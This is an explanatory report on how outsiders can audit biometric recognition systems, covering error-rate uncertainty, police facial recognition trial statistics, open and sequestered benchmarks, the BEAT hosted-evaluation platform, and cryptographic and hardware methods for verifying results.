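When a test produces errors, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty by resampling people. Suppose a test includes ten same-person comparisons for each of 100 people, and the service wrongly rejects 20 of the 1,000. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is 2%. If the auditor treated the comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.1% to 2.9%.

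Now suppose that two people caused all 20 rejections because the service never recognises them. A computer draws 100 names at random, putting each name back after drawing it, and includes all ten of a person's results each time their name is drawn. Some samples leave out both people, which gives an FNMR of 0%, while others include them five times in total, which gives 5%. After thousands of samples, the middle 95% of the FNMRs runs from 0% to 5%. This interval is much wider than the first because the test contains only 100 people's worth of evidence.

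A false match involves two people, so the resampling has more steps. In the FIDO Alliance's procedure, the laboratory draws 245 people with replacement. For each person, it draws 244 stored references belonging to others, then draws from that person's five login attempts. It calculates a false accept rate and repeats the whole process at least 1,000 times. The product passes if at least 80% of these rates are below 1 in 10,000. This standard is lenient, since a product whose true rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would still pass about one test in five.

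The FIDO Alliance's simulation suggests that a product can make 23 errors in 298,900 comparisons and pass. But the simulation scattered the errors at random. If one volunteer caused all 23, the procedure would give an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 1 in 7,000, and the product would fail.

When a test produces no errors, resampling can't give a useful confidence interval, because every resample also contains no errors and the interval has zero width. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) shows in simulations that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when errors are very rare. Two versions of resampling proposed by face recognition researchers gave intervals for false matches that were too narrow at every error rate simulated. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width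 when the error rate is near zero, with an adjustment for comparisons that share people.

### How uncertain are published results?

Academic researchers often test biometric systems on small datasets and report no uncertainty. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) estimates the uncertainty in such results. Its measure, BioQuake, takes the range of error counts expected by chance 95% of the time and divides half its width by the expected number of errors. For instance, one system had an FNMR of 0.20% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known set of web photographs. That is six errors in 3,000 same-person pairs. The 95% range is two to ten errors, so BioQuake is 4/6, or 67%. Another system had an FNMR of 0.37% on the same benchmark, with a BioQuake of 54%. The two systems' ranges overlap, so the difference in FNMR is weak evidence that the first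 system is better.

BioQuake also gives a rule for how many comparisons a test needs. To get within about 6% of the true error rate with 95% confidence, the number of comparisons should be roughly 1,000 divided by that rate. For an FNMR of 0.1%, that is a million same-person comparisons.

Fallahi and colleagues applied BioQuake to results on 62 datasets, counting different uses of the same data separately. The datasets covered eight kinds of biometrics, including faces, fingerprints, typing rhythm and brain signals. The measure exceeded 50% for 18 of the 62 FNMRs (29%) and 11 of the 62 FMRs (18%). They conclude that 29% of systems have uncertain "impostor acceptance rates", but in their results the 29% refers to FNMRs. The face datasets were generally larger, and their results were more reliable.

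At least one published rate looks impossible. The results table lists a typing study with an FNMR of 0.02% from 38 same-person comparisons, but one error in 38 would give a rate of 2.6%. Either the rate or the number of comparisons is wrong, or the study calculated the rate in some other way.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than BioQuake suggests, because the measure treats comparisons as independent. Fallahi and colleagues checked it on three face datasets and four recognition systems by drawing random comparisons and measuring how much the error rates varied. The predicted and measured variation had correlations above 0.97. But each check drew comparisons from one fixed group of people, so it did not measure how much the result would change with a different group. Fallahi and colleagues acknowledge that BioQuake may be less accurate when a dataset has few people and many samples,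 and they call it a lower bound.

### What a small audit can settle

An auditor can detect a large difference between groups with a few hundred volunteers. If a service fails to recognise 20% of one group and 5% of another, an audit with 100 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference about nine times in ten. Gender Shades found larger gaps than this. But if the rates are 2% and 1%, the auditor would need about 2,300 people per group for even an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

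Small audits can also expose a gross failure at the default setting. Suppose the vendor claims an FNMR of at most 1%, and the service rejects 10 of 100 people. If the claim were true, a result that bad would occur less than once in ten million audits. The auditor would then have to check that the volunteers' pictures were of the kind the vendor promised to handle.

A small audit can refute a claim of a very low false match rate (FMR) but cannot confirm it. If an auditor compares all 4,950 pairs among 100 people, a service with an FMR of one in a million has only a 0.5% chance of making any false match. A single false match would be strong evidence against the claim, once the auditor had ruled out a labelling mistake. Finding none would show at best that the FMR was below 1 in 1,650.

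To test a vendor's claim, the auditor also has to compare the same kind of pairs as the claim covers. Strangers of the same sex, age and origin resemble each other more than random strangers do, so a claim about random pairs may be true even if an audit of one community finds several false matches. Those false matches would still be a useful finding for that community.

### What do police records reveal?

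An auditor who cannot query a police system may be able to get its records of alerts and how officers responded to them. The Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex researchers observed the last six and analysed 42 alerts in Fussey and Murray (2019), *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*.

| What happened after the alert | Number |
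|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that it was the wrong person | 14 |
| An identity check showed that it was the right person | 8 |

Eight out of 42 is 19%, and the press reported that the system was 81% inaccurate. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the police instead divided the errors by the number of faces scanned and got an error rate of 0.1%.

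The 19% and 0.1% figures can both be right because they have different denominators. The 19% is the share of alerts that officers confirmed as correct, which matters to someone officers are about to stop. The 0.1% is roughly the chance that a passer-by triggers a false alert. If the police counted the other 34 alerts as errors, they must have scanned about 34,000 faces.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. Suppose 34,000 strangers and 10 wanted people walk past a system that wrongly flags 0.1% of strangers and recognises 80% of wanted people. It will produce 34 false alerts and 8 correct ones, so 19% of its alerts will be correct. If 100 wanted people walk past the same system with those strangers, it will produce 80 correct alerts, and the share will rise to 70%.

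The 81% is uncertain, though, because eight was only the number of matches that officers had verified, as Fussey and Murray warned. Nobody checked the identities of 20 of the people, and if all of them had been on the watchlist, 67% of the alerts would have been correct. That is very unlikely, because officers had compared the pictures and rejected 16 of those matches. But the officers' judgement was also unreliable, since they stopped the wrong person 14 times out of 22. An evaluation of similar trials in South Wales counted an alert as false if the officers rejected it. By that method, the false share in London would have been 16 out of 42, or 38%.

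None of these percentages shows how many wanted people the system missed. In the example above, the system recognised 8 of 10 wanted people. If 80 had walked past and it had recognised the same 8, the alerts would look the same, but the TPIR would be 10% instead of 80%. Sadek and colleagues describe how the Metropolitan Police's system deletes the data of anyone who does not trigger a match, within a few seconds. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also means that nobody can check afterwards for people the system missed. At the workshop, a presentation on police use described the algorithms as accurate and cited 13 deployments in a year without a false alert, but a system that never recognised anyone would also have produced no false alerts.

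The Metropolitan Police used a separate "blue list" of officers and technical staff to monitor the system's performance in these trials, years before its 2022 test with volunteers. Staff know where the cameras are, and their photographs may be better than those of wanted people, so this kind of test probably makes the system look better than it is. But the police can count how often their own staff walk past the cameras, and so work out how often the system misses them.

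### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see more than inputs and outputs. Auditors with only query access cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones might cause trouble. They can find failures this way but, without additional assumptions, cannot guarantee that there are no others. With access to the model's internal values, they can search for failures by calculating which small changes to a picture would alter its score the most. They can also examine parts of the system separately. Training data and development records can point to further problems, such as groups of people who are missing from the data.

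An auditor can estimate an error rate from queries alone if the sample is large enough. The main additional assumption is that the auditor has drawn the test subjects at random from the people who will use the system. Even with the code, someone would still have to run the program on pairs of faces and count the matches to find the false match rate (FMR).

Cen and Alur make a similar argument for AI systems in general. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor needs access to the finished model to get direct evidence about it. They consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because an auditor can run the same test on competing products and repeat it after an update. A provider could treat auditors' queries differently from customers', however, so their claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system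 behaves in practice is too strong.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that auditors often need more access. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, and want auditors to state in every audit what access they had.

Auditors have a much stronger case for deeper access when the concern is deliberate attack. A false match rate (FMR) covers only what the FIDO Alliance calls "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. It doesn't measure how well the system resists someone who wears a mask or designs a pattern to fool the software. Recruiting more random volunteers doesn't help, because they won't try these attacks. An auditor can test known attacks through queries, but access to the model makes it easier to find new ones.

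Deeper access also helps explain errors. Suppose an audit finds that a service fails to match 20% of older women. The software may have failed to find their faces, or it may have found them and given the image pairs low scores. If the service returns only "no match", the auditor cannot tell which happened, and the vendor may not know what to fix.

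## How much can open benchmarks check?

An open benchmark is a set of test images that researchers can download with identity labels and scoring rules. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, was long the standard benchmark for faces. It has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, and its usual test uses 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. The tester splits the pairs into ten parts, chooses a threshold for each, and averages the accuracy, which is the share of pairs the software gets right. Because the pairs are fixed, anyone with the same software can rerun a published test and should get the same figure.

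Outsiders can also find and repair faults in an open test. In LFW, the average age gap is 14.85 years between the two people in a stranger pair, but only 4.94 years between the two photographs in a same-person pair. Software could therefore reject some stranger pairs based on the apparent age difference alone. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* that other researchers made a version called CALFW, which pairs the pictures differently so that the average gap is between 16 and 17 years for both kinds of pair. Only people with access to NIST's mugshots could find a similar flaw in them.

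Old tests can also yield new measurements. LFW's accuracy figure combines false matches and false non-matches. Borsukiewicz and colleagues instead calculated the FNMR of 24 face recognition models on LFW and other sets, at thresholds that allowed 1 false match in 100, 1 in 1,000, or none. They published their code, so others can check these figures or choose different thresholds.

### LFW became too easy

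*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best reported accuracy on LFW rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. At that level the benchmark can hardly separate one model from another. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) lists 99.83% for ArcFace and 99.80% for EdgeFace-S, a model about one eighteenth the size. The difference is two pairs out of 6,000, so a couple of wrong labels could reverse the order.

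Companies became interested in LFW as the scores rose. Only 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the website gained a disclaimer saying that LFW should not be used to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for a commercial purpose, citing the lack of diversity in the people, poses and lighting. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposed a standard form for describing datasets, used LFW as an example and warned against high-stakes uses. Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their LFW scores.

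### Withdrawn data keeps circulating

LFW stayed online, but the creators of several other collections withdrew them. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs, used mostly for training. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus, meant for testing software that follows a person from camera to camera. Both went offline in April 2019, after an investigation by Harvey and Laplace criticised how the creators had gathered the data and how others were using it. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules. Microsoft told the press only that "the research challenge is over". The University of Washington later stopped distributing Megaface too, including the million pictures that Amazon searched in its test of Rekognition.

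People kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were taken down. Peng and colleagues sampled 20% of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M 54 times and DukeMTMC 73 times, mostly through derived datasets, which suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses in all. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from Academic Torrents and the Internet Archive, and 20 online code repositories still offered models trained on it.

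Withdrawing a dataset makes earlier results harder to check, though it doesn't make them wrong. Researchers who respect the withdrawal cannot rerun the test, and those who rerun it on an old copy may not know whether the data is the same. MS-Celeb-1M, for example, has at least five "cleaned" versions, because other researchers tried to remove its many labelling mistakes. Authors also often cite datasets vaguely. Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset a citation referred to in 42 of 446 cases.

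Researchers who already have a copy of a discontinued dataset can often keep using it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues (2026) included IJB-B and IJB-C among their seven real benchmarks, although *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) had already described both as discontinued. Someone without a copy may be unable to reproduce that part of the study, even with the published code.

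### A benchmark built on consent

Xiang and colleagues introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature*. Sony AI, Sony's research division, built it as an alternative to pictures taken from the web without permission. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony AI required that participants consent to the publication of their pictures and the processing of their biometric data, and be paid at least the local minimum wage. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so testers don't have to guess these from a face.

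Some contributors may still have sent in pictures of other people. Sony AI removed 3,848 images because it suspected this. It then checked 400 of the remaining people by hand and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. Those 14 may have submitted their own pictures, but a similar share of the people Sony AI did not check by hand could be in the dataset without their knowledge.

Anyone can download FHIBE for free after giving a name, an organisation and a purpose, and companies may use it too. Its terms forbid users to identify the people in the images, share the images, or train software on them, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. They also forbid using it to evaluate law enforcement tools, according to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*. So an auditor could not use FHIBE to test the Essex Police system, even with the force's help.

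Xiang and colleagues tested software for eight tasks, including face verification. They ran three freely available verification models at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and all three were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The researchers traced this to hairstyles, which varied more in that group. Anyone who downloads the FHIBE dataset can test that explanation, for example by comparing only image pairs with the same hairstyle. Outsiders could not test whether headdresses explained the false matches among Somali women in NIST's results.

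The images also helped explain a conflict between two benchmarks. Software that finds people in pictures was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older set. Xiang and colleagues found that one program's accuracy depended heavily on how much of the body was visible. Among images that showed most of the body, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. That subset is smaller, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference. Still, the Essex tests have had no comparable follow-up.

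Users can also look for labelling mistakes. In FHIBE, identity codes were assigned separately to people who submitted photographs and to people who appear beside them, so a few people have two codes. This can make correct matches look like false ones. The published counts imply that 147 people appear in both roles, but they don't show how many of them have two codes. Hutiri and Hoag advise leaving pictures that show two people out of verification tests.

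The FHIBE evaluation still depends partly on the older datasets. Two of the three verification models were trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and the third on VGGFace2, which its creators have also withdrawn.

### What happens when someone withdraws?

People pictured in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI then deletes their pictures, replaces them where possible with pictures of someone of similar age, pronouns and ancestry, and releases a new version. It emails users, who must delete the old version. This gives people control over their pictures, but nobody is allowed to keep the exact data behind an earlier result.

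One person's withdrawal from FHIBE could change a score noticeably even if the software stayed the same. Xiang and colleagues formed 15,474 same-person pairs from FHIBE's face images, so an FNMR of 1% would mean about 155 errors. Someone with ten photographs, the most that Sony AI accepted, contributes 45 pairs. If the software failed on all 45 and that person withdrew, the FNMR would fall to about 0.7%, before any replacement.

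Version numbers would at least show whether two teams used the same images. The image count can't, because replacements keep it steady. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* still listed the original 10,318 images in June 2026, but readers can't tell from that figure whether anyone had withdrawn.

Teams could also publish the score for every pair of images, along with the two images' codes. After a withdrawal, other researchers could leave out the affected pairs and compare old and new software on the remaining images. FHIBE's consent form probably permits this, since participants accept that withdrawing does not undo earlier publications. But the saved scores would not show how new software would have handled the deleted images.

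### Can synthetic faces replace real ones?

Image generators can produce several pictures of a person who does not exist, so publishing them requires nobody's consent and nobody can later withdraw it. But there is also no real person against whom to check whether two pictures show the same face. A generator may draw one "person" too inconsistently for any software to match the pictures, or draw different "people" who look too much alike.

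Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared 12 synthetic datasets with 7 real ones by ranking the same 24 models on each. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. The two best synthetic sets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, averaged 0.87 across four error measures. Two sets designed specifically for testing averaged 0.03 and −0.52.

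They concluded that good synthetic sets can support reliable comparisons, partly because real sets also disagree with one another. On the strictest measure, which allows no false matches, MorphFace's average agreement with the real sets was 0.79, while the real sets' average agreement with one another ranged from 0.58 to 0.78.

A correlation of 0.87 still allows a lot of disagreement about the best models. If two rankings of 24 models agreed on the bottom fourteen but reversed the top ten, their correlation would be 0.86. A benchmark like this can separate good models from bad ones, but it is much less useful to a buyer choosing among the best. Some of the 24 models had also trained on synthetic faces, including faces from Vec2Face, which may have helped them on that set.

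The synthetic sets did not reproduce the error rates measured on real sets. At a threshold allowing 1 false match in 1,000, the false non-match rate (FNMR) differed from that on real sets by an average of 12 percentage points for MorphFace and 11 for Vec2Face. One reason may be that each synthetic test had only 3,000 pairs of different people, so the three most similar pairs largely determined the threshold.

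Apila had far more pairs and still found large errors. He used two synthetic sets to choose thresholds for EdgeFace-S, then measured the false match rate (FMR) on Color FERET, which contains portraits taken under controlled conditions, and CFPW, which contains more varied pictures. Every threshold in the table was meant to give an FMR of 0.1%.

| Synthetic set used to choose the threshold | FMR on Color FERET | FMR on CFPW | FMR on the other synthetic set |
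|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.0007% | 0.0005% | 2.39% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.0002% | below 0.0002% | 0.0006% |

The thresholds were much too strict for real faces because different synthetic people resembled each other more than different real people do. Their average similarity scores were 0.107 and 0.199, compared with 0.015 in both real sets. Apila considered that FLUXSyn-ID's thresholds transferred reasonably well to Color FERET, where the software still recognised almost everyone. That may satisfy a border agency, but the estimated false match rate of 0.1% was about 140 times too high. With Syn-Multi-PIE's threshold, the software rejected 28% of the same-person pairs in CFPW.

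Apila tested only one small model, so other software may behave differently. But his results support the advice in *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* (2026), a report by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases. The report strongly recommends using real operational data to measure accuracy and describes synthetic data as useful for testing other properties, such as processing speed.

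### Do open and sequestered tests agree?

Rankings on open benchmarks may not match NIST's either. The models ranked somewhat differently across the real datasets in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' study, and most of those datasets contain pictures quite unlike NIST's mugshots and visa photographs. Comparing the rankings directly would require running the same programs in both tests. A developer could make this possible by submitting a model to NIST and publishing the identical library with its checksum. Anyone could then run it on open images and compare the results with NIST's. Several leading developers would have to do this to show whether the top programs rank in the same order in both tests, which is what buyers most need to know.

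Auditors cannot run open benchmarks on many closed products. A phone that unlocks by face uses its own sensor and usually offers no way to load a photograph. A cloud service may accept photographs, but an auditor using FHIBE would first have to establish whether sending its images to the vendor breaks the dataset's ban on redistributing them. If the vendor trained or tuned its software on a public dataset, a high score on that dataset would prove little.

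Open sets are also usually too small to measure the low false match rates that large searches require. LFW has 3,000 pairs of strangers, so the lowest nonzero rate it can measure is 1 in 3,000, while NIST often sets thresholds at about 1 in 33,000. Xiang and colleagues drew nearly five million stranger pairs from FHIBE, but the pairs came from fewer than 2,000 people, which limits how much information the extra pairs add. Consent makes a larger set expensive. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for the images it collected and published just over a third of them, which works out to about $30 per published image. At that price, two photographs each of 100,000 people would cost $6 million, not including legal work, quality checks and staff.

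## Can a result be verified while the data stays private?

Outsiders can test software on a private collection of pictures without the owner publishing it, by sending their programs to run where the data is held. NIST works this way, but only NIST can start a run. On a shared platform, other researchers can also start runs, so they can reproduce a result without holding the data.

### How the BEAT platform worked

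The Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland built such a platform, BEAT, with European Union funding. An experiment on it had four steps:

1. An administrator copied a dataset onto Idiap's servers and wrote a "view", a small program that fed the samples to experiments under the data owner's rules.
2. A researcher arranged blocks into a processing chain, for example one block to extract features, one to compare them and one to count errors. The researcher then chose or uploaded an algorithm for each block.
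3. Idiap's computers ran the blocks in order and stored what each one produced. The researcher saw the error rates and graphs but could not export the data passing between blocks.
4. The researcher could ask for an attestation, a public page on which Idiap certified the result and froze everything behind it.

An attestation made the processing chain public, but the algorithms could stay "execute-only", meaning that others could run them but not read them. Idiap's terms of service (2014) did not allow an owner who had chosen this option to remove the algorithm later. This is a big advantage over a commercial cloud service, whose vendor can replace the model at any time.

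A rerun on BEAT could be a weaker check than it seemed. To save time, the platform skipped any block it had already processed under identical conditions, so if someone reran an unchanged experiment, the platform might have returned the stored result instead of recomputing it.

*BEAT* also claims that banning the export of intermediate data guarantees privacy. That claim is too strong, because an error rate can itself carry information. An uploaded program could work normally if a certain pixel was dark and return random scores if it was light, and the error rate would then reveal which it was. One run leaks very little, but users could schedule as many experiments as they liked.

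### The keystroke competition

In 2016 researchers in Madrid used BEAT for a competition in recognising people by their typing rhythm. Morales, Fierrez and colleagues describe it in *Keystroke Biometrics Ongoing Competition* (2016). The data came from 300 people who typed their own names in four sessions over four months, and from others who typed those names as impostors. For each person, a system received four genuine samples and had to score 20 further unlabelled attempts, some genuine and some by impostors.

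The organisers put a simple baseline system on the platform, and its attestation, published by Idiap (2016), gives an equal error rate of 18.6%, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are the same. The page lists the FMR as 0.186165 and the FNMR as 0.185841. With 20 attempts for each of the 100 people in this run, those decimals are only possible if the system accepted 183 of 983 impostor attempts and rejected 189 of 1,017 genuine ones. A reader can therefore recover the counts from the attestation, although the organisers had kept the number of genuine attempts per person secret.

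The run covered 100 people because competitors could submit to BEAT without limit and see their results immediately. To discourage tuning, the organisers saved the full set of 300 for the final weeks.

For the published ranking, developers from four institutions ran their 31 systems on their own computers instead of on BEAT. They downloaded the unlabelled test samples and sent in their systems' scores. The organisers could calculate error rates from these but could not confirm which program had produced the scores.

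Letting participants run the systems on their own computers may also have made the task easier. The winning system, from the US Army Research Laboratory, had an equal error rate of 5.32%, which rose to 20.17% when the organisers left out its last step, a rescaling of the scores. That step apparently used the average and spread of all twenty attempts made under one person's name. A real login system has to judge the first attempt before the others are made. A platform that supplied one attempt at a time, and cleared the program's memory in between, would have prevented the system from using the other attempts.

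Outsiders can check the winning result without BEAT. The laboratory published the code for all its systems, and ATVS Biometric Research Group's *Keystroke Biometrics Ongoing Competition (KBOC)* now offers the whole database to anyone who signs a licence. The database could be shared because typing rhythms are easier to release than mugshots.

### What became of BEAT?

BEAT continued for some years after its original project ended. In June 2020, *Lifelong Learning for Machine Translation Evaluation Plan* (Barrault, Costa-Jussa and colleagues, 2020) still included instructions for submitting translation systems to it. The keystroke competition's website has since added a notice that the platform "has migrated", with a link to Idiap's web archive. The 2016 attestation was still online in July 2026, including Idiap's statement that it had kept everything needed to reproduce the result. It is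 unclear whether anyone outside Idiap can still run the experiment. The terms of service never guaranteed this, since they allow Idiap to end anyone's access without notice.

Such a platform is expensive to keep running. BEAT had nearly 80,000 lines of code, and its designers planned to open it with 120 processor cores and 20 terabytes of storage for intermediate results. Grants usually pay for building something new, but the bills for repairs and electricity continue after the grants end. Idiap's *Biometrics Evaluation and Testing (BEAT)* had described most biometric evaluations as short-lived and disconnected.

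An exact rerun needs the old operating system and software packages, but a server connected to the internet needs new ones to stay secure. Anjos, Abbet and Marcel (2014), in *Reproducible Biometrics Evaluation and Testing with the BEAT Platform*, planned to treat results from before an update as "outdated - but still valid". That label is reasonable for a record of what happened, but after enough updates nobody may be able to reproduce the numbers.

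BEAT also ran only Python programs. Its designers listed as a limitation that it did not support privately compiled software, which is how commercial vendors usually deliver their products. The platform therefore suited university research better than the closed systems whose results are hardest to check.

A later keystroke competition avoided the need for private data. *KVC-onGoing* (2024) uses public databases of typing by more than 185,000 people.

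### Hosted tests in Bologna and India

The University of Bologna has run a hosted evaluation, FVC-onGoing, since 2009. It grew out of four fingerprint competitions and now also covers palmprints and face morphing. A morph is a picture blended from two people's faces, which might let both people use the same passport.

The university holds the test data and, according to Pellegrini (2024) in *Evaluating Morphing Attack Detectors*, runs submissions without an internet connection and shuffles the inputs so that a program can't work out the answers from their order. Participants can send a Windows program, a Python script or a library in NIST's format. They can recreate the morphing test's software environment on their own computers to find faults before submitting. The datasets never change, and new images form a new benchmark, so scores on each benchmark are comparable across years.

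Participants see their scores before deciding whether to publish them. By 9 July 2026, FVC-onGoing had evaluated 9,104 algorithms and published 382 results, or about 4%. Many of the others were probably trial runs or early versions, but lucky scores are still more likely to appear in the public table than unlucky ones. NIST prevents this by publishing every result under the developer's name.

Some of the morphing tests are also less informative than their size suggests. One has 25,200 attempts with morphs but only 300 with genuine photographs. By the rule of three, a detector that raised no false alarms on those 300 could still wrongly flag up to about 1% of honest applicants. A passport office with a million applications a year could therefore wrongly flag up to about 10,000 people annually.

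Money may matter less in Bologna because the costs are spread out. According to EINSTEIN's *Benchmarking and Datasets*, three European projects have supported the morphing tests, one after another. The fingerprint tests ran on the same modest computer for their first ten years.

India's tests are newer and were competitions with a closing date. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the national identity system Aadhaar, organised them with the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. The fingerprint test used prints from children aged 5 to 10 and from the same children 5 to 10 years later (UIDAI, 2025). Few other organisations could assemble such a collection. Face and iris tests followed between December 2025 and February 2026, with 531 registrations (UIDAI, 2026).

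Biometric Update's *Innovatrics algorithm tops UIDAI facial recognition challenge* gives the winner's false match rate (FMR) as 0.02, which could mean 2% or 0.02%. Either figure is hard to use without the false non-match rate (FNMR) at the same threshold.

| | Who holds the test data | Who can see the code | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Idiap | Whoever the developer allows; Idiap stores it and promises confidentiality | What the developer releases; an attestation opens the result and the processing chain |
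| Keystroke competition ranking | The organisers, with unlabelled copies sent to participants | Only the developer, unless published | Error rates of all 31 systems; participants could stay anonymous |
| Bologna | The university | The university, if the developer sends a readable script | Results that the developer chooses to publish |
| India | The organisers | Unclear | Winners and a scoreboard |

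In Bologna and India, an outsider still has to trust that the organiser ran the right program on the right data. Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust.

### Committing to the files before the test

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, like the checksums NIST publishes for fingerprint software. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 code, so publishing a file's code commits the publisher to one version of the file without revealing it.

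Suppose a laboratory is about to test Acme's face matcher. On Monday, Acme publishes a cryptographic hash of its program, and the laboratory publishes a hash of a file containing the images, identity labels, threshold and counting rules. The laboratory runs the test on Tuesday and reports a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2%. A year later, a customer finds far more errors and suspects somebody cheated. An expert whom both sides trust receives the program and the file in confidence and computes their hashes. If the laboratory has changed even one label since Monday, the file's hash will differ from the published one. If both hashes match and a rerun gives 2%, the expert has reproduced the result, and the customer has to look for another explanation for the extra errors.

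The laboratory needs to add a long secret random number to each item before hashing it, because anyone can test guesses against a plain hash. If the laboratory published a separate hash of a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. If it published a hash of each image, someone with a copy of a mugshot could hash the copy and find out whether it was in the test.

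The laboratory can also commit to a collection in a way that lets it reveal single images. It hashes each image together with its label and a random number, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and keeps combining pairs until one code is left, which it publishes. If the collection has 10,000 images, the laboratory can later prove that one of them belonged to it by showing that image and about 14 codes. An auditor could pick 150 images at random and ask to see only those. If 2% of the labels were wrong, the sample would contain at least one wrong label about 95% of the time, although the auditor would still have to recognise it as wrong.

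This arrangement would also help when people withdraw their consent, as they can from Sony AI's benchmark. The laboratory could delete a person's picture and keep only its code, and others could still verify the remaining pictures.

Commitments are easy to make. If both test reports in the Essex case had included the software's commitment code, readers would know whether the Cambridge team and the National Physical Laboratory had tested the same version. But commitments need rules. Unless the laboratory accepts only one code per entrant, Acme could publish codes for ten programs and later mention only the one that did best. The codes also don't show that anyone ran the test, so somebody with access to both files has to run it again.

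### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to rerun the test. It lets one party convince others that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applies this to tests of accuracy and fairness. The vendor keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) secret, while the test inputs are public. Anyone can then check that the model with those weights achieves the claimed score on those inputs.

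The vendor first commits to the weights. Software rewrites the model as a long list of additions and multiplications, and records every intermediate value for each input. It encodes the record in polynomials so that the required equations between them hold only if every step is correct. The verifier checks the equations at a random point instead of repeating the steps. This works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is 33 million (about 2^25) and there are about 2^254 points to choose from, the chance that a false equation passes is less than 1 in 2^229.

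Checking a proof is quick, but making one takes far more computing than running the model. The computing needed grows with the number of operations, so proofs are much easier to make for small networks than for large ones. It also grows with the number of images. If a proof took one minute per image, a test with 10,000 images would take a week on one machine. The 18 million images in NIST's 2019 demographic report would take 34 years, though many machines could share the work.

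Public inputs are a poor fit for biometrics because the images are often more sensitive than the software. A proof can hide the images as well, but whoever makes it must have both the images and the weights. A vendor making the proof would need the evaluator's sequestered images, while an evaluator making it would need the vendor's weights in a readable form, which is more than NIST asks for now.

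### Hardware that signs a record of the run

Secure hardware offers a way to verify a result without exposing the data. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. A vendor and an evaluator can each check this signature before sending in their encrypted files. The program decrypts the files inside the sealed area, runs the test and releases the score, along with hashes of the model and the data.

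Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and colleagues (2025) proposed this design in *Attestable Audits* for cases where the vendor and the auditor don't trust each other. The design also lets later users check that they are using the model that passed the audit. The prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama-3.1, a language model from Meta whose smallest version has 8 billion parameters. Face matchers are usually much smaller, so model size should not be an obstacle.

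The method could have let NIST test Rekognition in Amazon's data centre without Amazon being able to see the images. But every part of the cloud service that handled images would have had to run in sealed memory.

Outsiders would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the evaluator. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such processors. This is easier with physical access, which a vendor has if it hosts the test on its own machines. An evaluator testing with police mugshots might reasonably prefer a machine in its own building.

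Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor secure hardware appears to have produced a published error rate for a face or fingerprint system.

### Correct calculations on the wrong data

All of these methods take the images and labels as given. A proof will confirm "false matches" caused by wrong identity labels, because the program counted them correctly. An evaluator could also leave out every blurred photograph before committing to the dataset, and the proof of the resulting low error rate would still be valid.

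Valid proofs of both Essex results would leave much of the gap between them unexplained, because the proofs would contain no information about the street, the cameras or the quality of the reference photographs.

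## What do vendor statements and certificates prove?

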